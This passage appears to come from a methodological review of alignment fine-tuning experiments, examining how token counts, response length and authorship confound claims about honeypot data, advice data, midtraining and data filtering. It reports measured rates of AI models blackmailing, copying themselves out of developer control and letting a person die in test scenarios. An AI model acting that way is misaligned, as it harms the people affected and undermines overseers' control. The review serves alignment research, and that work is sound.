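| Honeypot transcripts in which the assistant resists | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More transcripts with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations giving advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

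### Ethical reasoning or longer responses

To make the honeypot datasets, Claude generated scenarios similar to the test, and an AI judge kept the transcripts in which the assistant resisted. To obtain responses with ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions, such as to act transparently and leave final decisions to humans, to the system prompt while sampling. They deleted these instructions before training. The two datasets of about 30 million tokens therefore match on the kind of scenario, the final behaviour and the amount of text, but differ in how the assistant explains itself.

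The datasets could still differ in the number of transcripts, because the added instructions change how many responses pass the judge. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of transcripts is unlikely to explain the gap, at least for the datasets they rechecked. A difference in length could still explain it.

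The reasoned responses may well have been longer. The plain dataset has about 10,000 transcripts, averaging about 3,000 tokens each. If the reasoned dataset had only 8,000 transcripts, its 29 million tokens would average about 3,600 each. If a typical plain response were 600 tokens long, those extra 600 tokens would double its length. Kutasov and colleagues turned off the model's private thinking, so the reasoning is part of the visible response, and any added length would probably count toward the loss.

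Length alone is still a poor explanation for the drop from 15% to 3%. When the reasoned dataset grew from 29 to 85 million tokens, the misalignment rate fell from about 3% to 1%, roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of text. If the plain dataset followed the same pattern, cutting its rate to a fifth would take about five times as much text. The conclusion that better responses matter more than additional ones therefore probably still holds.

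In small experiments reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) included controls for whether the ethical content of the reasoning matters. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems whose solutions boxed the final answer, then tested whether it also boxed answers to other kinds of question. It did so 10.3% of the time. When every training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

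De la Fuente and Conmy then replaced that sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The rate was 62.5%, so more than half of the gain appeared without any mention of boxes. Other neutral sentences produced rates between 21.5% and 44.5%. They have no explanation for this. Without testing the neutral sentences, they would have credited the whole gain to the stated reason.

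Their experiment on concern for animals is closer to Anthropic's. They generated 2,500 responses that gave animal suffering as a reason, then had GPT-4.1 replace that reason with practical ones such as cost or cleanliness, while keeping the recommendation and roughly the same level of detail. A model trained on the original responses showed more concern for animals on new questions than one trained on the practical versions. Both datasets contained reasoning, so the difference came from which reasons the responses gave. Replacing the ethical reasons in the honeypot responses with equally long practical ones would test Anthropic's conclusion directly.

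### What "28 times" measures

In the advice dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma. One user, for example, designs security for a power grid and wants to let automated defences act without human approval more often. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, which is the 28-fold gain in efficiency (85/3) that Kutasov and colleagues report. This comparison holds the outcome fixed and measures how much text each dataset needed to reach it.

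The ratio of 28 depends on counting total tokens. Kutasov and colleagues do not report supervised tokens, gradient steps or the number of advice conversations. They print one conversation chosen at random, which has roughly 1,100 tokens, about two thirds of them in the response. If it is typical, the advice dataset has around 2,700 conversations. At 3,000 tokens per transcript, the honeypot dataset has about 28,000 transcripts. The advice data would then be about 10 times as efficient per conversation. The check at 8,000 transcripts probably left out the advice data too, because if the advice dataset had 8,000 conversations, they would average only 375 tokens.

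The ranking is much more certain than the ratio. The honeypots could do better per conversation only if the advice dataset held more than 28,000 conversations, which would then average about 100 tokens each. They could do better per supervised token only if their own responses averaged about 100 tokens or less, and even the short excerpts that Kutasov and colleagues print are longer than that. The remaining doubt is whether the advice run made many more passes over its data than the honeypot run. If it did, the two models could have received similar amounts of training.

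It is less clear why the advice data worked so well, because it differs from the honeypots in more than its scenarios. Claude also rewrote each advice response using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Skipping that step raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%.

| Scenarios | Instructions added while sampling | Instructions, then a rewrite of each response |
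|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | About 3% | Not reported |
| Advice | 19% | About 1% |

Without the rewrite, the advice data barely improved on the original 22%. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that advice data generalises better because it is unlike the test, but its efficiency could come largely from the rewriting. The comparison is missing a condition in which the honeypot responses are rewritten in the same way, which would separate the two explanations.

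The rewriting ablation is well designed because it changes only one step of the process. Kutasov and colleagues describe the result as a 19-fold reduction, but that number is sensitive to small errors in the rate. When they skipped a different step, the rewriting of prompts, the rate rose to 2%, and the increase was within the error bars. If the true rate for the full process were 2%, the reduction would be about tenfold.

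Separate evidence suggests that the model learns something broader from the advice data. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypots. The main comparison favoured the honeypot datasets because they resemble the honeypot tests. The broader assessment removes that advantage.

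### Documents, chats and tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, papers and other pretraining text. To compare documents with chats, they converted each document into a conversation in which the assistant answers a user's question with a lightly rephrased version of the document. The conversion keeps the content almost identical and the amount of supervised text similar. For every style of document tested, models trained on documents did better on factual questions about the constitution and invented fewer details about it. On open-ended questions about values, the difference was small. Documents therefore still teach facts better when the content is matched, but the evidence that they teach conduct better is weaker.

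A comparison that matches only the number of examples can greatly exaggerate the advantage of documents over questions and answers. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on about 2,500 documents linking AI systems with compassion for animals, and another on about 2,500 questions and answers on the same theme. The document model scored 76.8% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, and the question-and-answer model scored 40.4%. But every token in the documents entered the loss, so the document model trained on 5.12 million supervised tokens, while the answers contained only 0.19 million.

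Brazilek and Tidmarsh warn that this 27-fold difference prevents them from attributing the result to the document format. The two datasets were also generated in different ways. Converting the documents into chats, as Kutasov and colleagues did, would remove most of both differences.

A stronger control used the same process to generate documents about urban density, a topic with similar political associations. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% on the animal test, against 44.8% for the urban-density model. It also showed more compassion towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned. Training on synthetic documents in general does not explain these gains, since both models had it.

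Tice and colleagues (2026) used a more direct contrast. According to Brazilek and Tidmarsh's summary, models behaved better after training on documents that described AI systems as aligned, and worse after training on documents that described them as misaligned. The amount of training can't easily explain opposite effects from similar documents. Tice and colleagues also found that the effect survived later fine-tuning, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary instruction data greatly weakened theirs. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because they added documents to a model that already followed instructions, while Tice and colleagues began with base models. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing only the order.

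Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail became less frequent as they enlarged the document collection, up to 350 million tokens. They caution that the smaller collections were not random subsets of the larger ones and had slightly different contents, though they expect the effect to be negligible. Training on a larger collection also takes more gradient steps at a fixed batch size. The results are useful for deciding how many documents to generate, but they do not isolate the value of more distinct text.

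Kutasov and colleagues tested whether more varied reinforcement learning environments improve behaviour. They started from chats in which a user makes a harmful request and the system prompt is short or missing. They gave some of these chats tool definitions and a longer, more varied system prompt, but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request. At equal numbers of training steps, models trained on a mix of plain and altered chats improved faster on the honeypots.

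The comparison holds the requests and the steps fixed, so the altered chats probably helped. But it changes the tools and the system prompts together, and both changes make the training more closely resemble the honeypots, which also include tools and detailed instructions, so the gain could come from variety or from resemblance to the test. Separate runs that add only the tools or only the new system prompts would show how much each contributes.

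### Conflicting examples and midtraining tokens

Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and uses document-style text. In most of Anthropic's experiments with documents, the baseline model skipped this stage, so it also got less training. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave their control model an equal number of tokens of unrelated text.

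Baines and colleagues trained models to work as dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then went through general instruction training and a final stage with 8,192 examples of the task. In the ambiguous version of this final stage, the charter and the profit motive always favour the same crew. Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where the two conflict. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, picked the crew the charter favoured.

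| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter (190 million tokens) | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Unrelated text | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| Profit (190 million tokens) | 5 | 0 | 38 |

When all the examples were ambiguous, charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 53 percentage points over the control. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit reduced this difference to 8 points and lowered the control's rate from 37% to 5%. These 164 examples had so much influence partly because the other 8,028 fit either motive and so gave no evidence about which to follow.

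This comparison is well matched, since the number of examples, the number of training steps and the settings stayed the same. Baines and colleagues turned off packing in the final stage because packing changes which examples share a batch. The result also held for two smaller models, but most conditions had only one training run.

The comparison of token counts is harder to interpret. Baines and colleagues write that 190 million tokens of midtraining had less effect than a tiny number of conflicting tokens. They give that number as 45,000 in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix. At 300 to 1,200 tokens per example, 164 examples should contain between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. The 180,000 figure may count both passes over the data, but 45,000 looks too low. The next table uses 80,000 and shows how the ratio changes with the unit.

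| What is counted | Midtraining documents | Conflicting examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | 47.5 million | 80,000 | 600 |
| Processed tokens, all passes | 190 million | 160,000 | 1,200 |
| Supervised tokens, all passes | 190 million | About 3,200 | 59,000 |
| Steps that include any of them | About 1,450 | About 240 | 6 |

The number of supervised tokens is so small because the loss covers only the response, which makes up about 2% of each example and is often a single line naming the crew. In midtraining, the trainer receives documents as plain text, so the loss covers every token. The number of steps is much closer because a midtraining batch has 262,144 tokens, while a batch in the final stage has 32 examples, and about half of the final-stage batches contain at least one conflicting example.

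The stages also differed in ways other than the amount of data. The final stage used a learning rate ten times higher and trained an adapter instead of the full model. No later training followed that could undo its effects. The experiment shows that in this setting a few unambiguous examples late in training can override a preference that the model learned from a large collection of documents. Because of the differences between stages, it cannot establish that a fine-tuning token is worth a thousand midtraining tokens.

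Baines and colleagues used token matching more cleanly to test what makes midtraining documents effective. About half of their documents work through a specific decision, and the rest only describe the rules and their purpose. For Gemma 3 12B, they replaced all the worked decisions with an equal number of tokens of description. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model trained on the usual documents chose the charter's crew 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the model trained on descriptions alone and 22% for the control. Descriptions alone produced about a third of the gain over the control. Because the trainer packed the documents into equal batches, matching the tokens also matched the number of training steps.

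They made a similar substitution for two charter rules that fine-tuning never tested, replacing the worked decisions for those rules alone. With the usual documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the two rules 53% of the time, against 19% for its control, and Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time, against 26%. The substitution reduced both gains. This matters for anyone who hopes to use documents to teach behaviour that is too rare or dangerous to demonstrate.

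Their comparison using reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning had a weaker control, because the charter model had 190 million tokens of midtraining and its control had only 50 million. Midtraining made little difference in that comparison.

### Removing data at random

Researchers can also study a dataset by removing part of it and training again. This leaves less data and usually fewer training steps, so the natural control is to remove the same amount at random. Rosser and Lee used this design to find which training examples give an assistant its habits.

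Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and measured seven habits, including using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They scored each example for its likely contribution to a habit using several methods, including an AI judge, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and a gradient-based method. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

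For most habits, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired the word "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model validate feelings less often. Refusals were the exception and became much less common.

This control matches the number of examples, and with a fixed number of examples per batch it would also match the number of training steps. Rosser and Lee do not report matching length. If the selected examples were twice as long as average, removing 10% of the examples would remove 20% of the tokens, while random removal would take only 10%. That difference would normally make targeted removal look more effective, so it could not explain why targeted removal failed. If the selected examples were short, targeted removal would normally look less effective. Refusals are often brief, so their decline is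 harder to attribute to length.

In another experiment, which almost eliminates the problem, Rosser and Lee deleted only the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data. The examples, their content and nearly all their tokens stayed the same, but the trained model still used bold text in about as many answers. They also trained on programming problems alone, and most of the habits still appeared, though refusals did not increase. When they added the examples most associated with refusal to the programming data, refusals returned. Adding an equal amount of unrelated chat instead would show whether refusals returned because of those particular examples or just because the data was more varied.

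Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly prompted it to act like an assistant. They used a 1% sample of the full dataset and trained only an adapter, so filtering might work differently at full scale.

They also checked the methods on emergent misalignment, where they knew which data caused the problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats and used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

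| Method of removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7 |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9 |
| Gradients | 4,249 | 12.2 |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1 |
| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7 |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0.0 |

An inability to find relevant examples therefore does not fully explain why the methods fail on ordinary habits. In the table, however, the gradient method removed more risky examples than the simple activation method but left twice as much misalignment. The two methods may have removed examples of different lengths, since gradient scores can depend on length, or the gap may reflect variation between training runs. Reporting the number of tokens removed from each source would test the first explanation.

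Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of insecure with secure code replaces the harmful data instead of removing it. This keeps the task and format the same while changing whether the code is safe, so it tests the effect of the data's content better than comparing each model with itself before training.

### Who wrote the responses

Two datasets can match on prompts, examples and tokens but differ in which model wrote the responses. To test how much this matters, De la Fuente and Conmy took responses that GPT-4.1 had written about animal welfare or about an AI system's own continued operation. They had either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B rewrite the responses to make the reasons more explicit, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version.

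Training the model on its own rewrites lowered its score on the GPQA science questions from about 73% to between 67% and 69%. Training it on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered the score to between 57% and 60%. But the GPT-4.1 rewrites also taught the target behaviour more strongly. Someone comparing two datasets by different authors could mistake either effect for a difference in what the responses teach.

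Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, preserved GPQA scores about as well as the student's own rewrites, so the author's greater capability was not the problem. GPQA scores fell more when the text was less probable under the student model. The choice of author also matters for documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used identical templates with three generators, and the trained models scored 46.7% on the animal test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with Grok-4-Fast, with one training run each.

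Model-Spec Midtraining, a 2026 method, trains a model on documents about a specification of its values and then on responses that follow that specification. Its developers compared the full method with training on the responses alone, which holds the fine-tuning data fixed but gives the midtrained model additional training. Authorship also complicates the evidence, because in the version that de la Fuente and Conmy retested, Claude Opus wrote the responses used to train a different model, Qwen3-32B.

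| Released model | Harmful actions, average (%) | Copying itself out (%) | Murder scenario (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses alone | 12.3 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 46.0 |
| Midtraining, then responses | 4.3 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 56.6 |

Midtraining improved the average, but only because the model stopped trying to copy itself out of its developer's control. It did slightly worse in the scenario where it could let a person die. Both models had lost a good deal of ability, since the original Qwen3-32B scores about 70% on GPQA. De la Fuente and Conmy then gave both models the same harmless fine-tuning. At its worst point, the model trained only on responses had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, and the midtrained model had lost 39%. Because the later training was held fixed, the comparison supports the claim that midtraining makes the behaviour more durable, although it rests on one run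 of each.

To prevent the loss of ability, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed 9,963 responses by Opus with 2,956 ordinary answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself. GPQA rose from 48% to 69%, and harmful actions stayed near 4%. The mixture also contained more examples, so their full-parameter runs took 404 steps instead of 312, and the extra training might have helped.

One control repeated the training with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same 2,956 prompts. Qwen then scored 38.9% on GPQA, compared with 71.7% in the matching run on its own answers. Both runs used the same prompts and the same number of examples and steps, so the difference came from the answers, although their length may also have varied. Many of the wrong answers were unfinished. Qwen gave a final answer to 52.5% of questions after training on Sonnet's answers and to 99.0% after training on its own.

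Authorship is less likely to explain Anthropic's results. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice responses and was trained on them, both with and without the rewriting step, so the author stayed the same while the misalignment rate fell from 19% to 1%.

### Open questions and wrong conclusions

Most of the doubts about these studies are that their conclusions are underdetermined, meaning that nobody has run the comparisons that would separate them from rival conclusions. Fewer of the doubts are that a conclusion is wrong, meaning that someone has run such a comparison and got a different answer.

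| Underdetermined conclusion | Run that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Advice data is efficient because it is unlike the test | Rewrite the honeypot responses in the same way |
| Documents teach compassion better than questions and answers | Turn the same documents into chats |
| Variety in the environments improves conduct | Add the tools and the system prompts separately |
| Filtering cannot remove most of an assistant's habits | Match random removals on length, using the full dataset |

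Some conclusions turned out to be wrong. The clearest case is the claim that mixed-policy training is superior, which no longer held in mathematics once researchers corrected the SFT baselines. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that training on documents was more robust to later fine-tuning than training on questions and answers, but their own scores suggest the opposite.

| Ordinary examples in later training | Trained on documents (%) | Trained on questions and answers (%) |
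|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The document model lost most of its lead within 2,500 examples, and by 5,000 the difference was no longer significant. The lead lasted that long because it was so large at the start, and its initial size may reflect the 27-fold difference in supervised tokens.

Rosser and Lee caught a possible error of this kind by testing habits that the filter was not meant to affect. One filtered model referred to ethical frameworks much less often, but it also scored like the model before fine-tuning on every other habit. The retraining had failed to produce a normal assistant, which could have been mistaken for successful removal of the habit.

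Differences in measurement can mislead just as differences in training can. De la Fuente and Conmy found a gap of 8.3 percentage points in harmful actions between two models tested at different times. When they tested both in the same session, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. An earlier AI grader had also counted about twice as many murders as it should have, and its error varied across the models it graded. They now use one grader throughout and retest the original model whenever they have to combine results from separate sessions.
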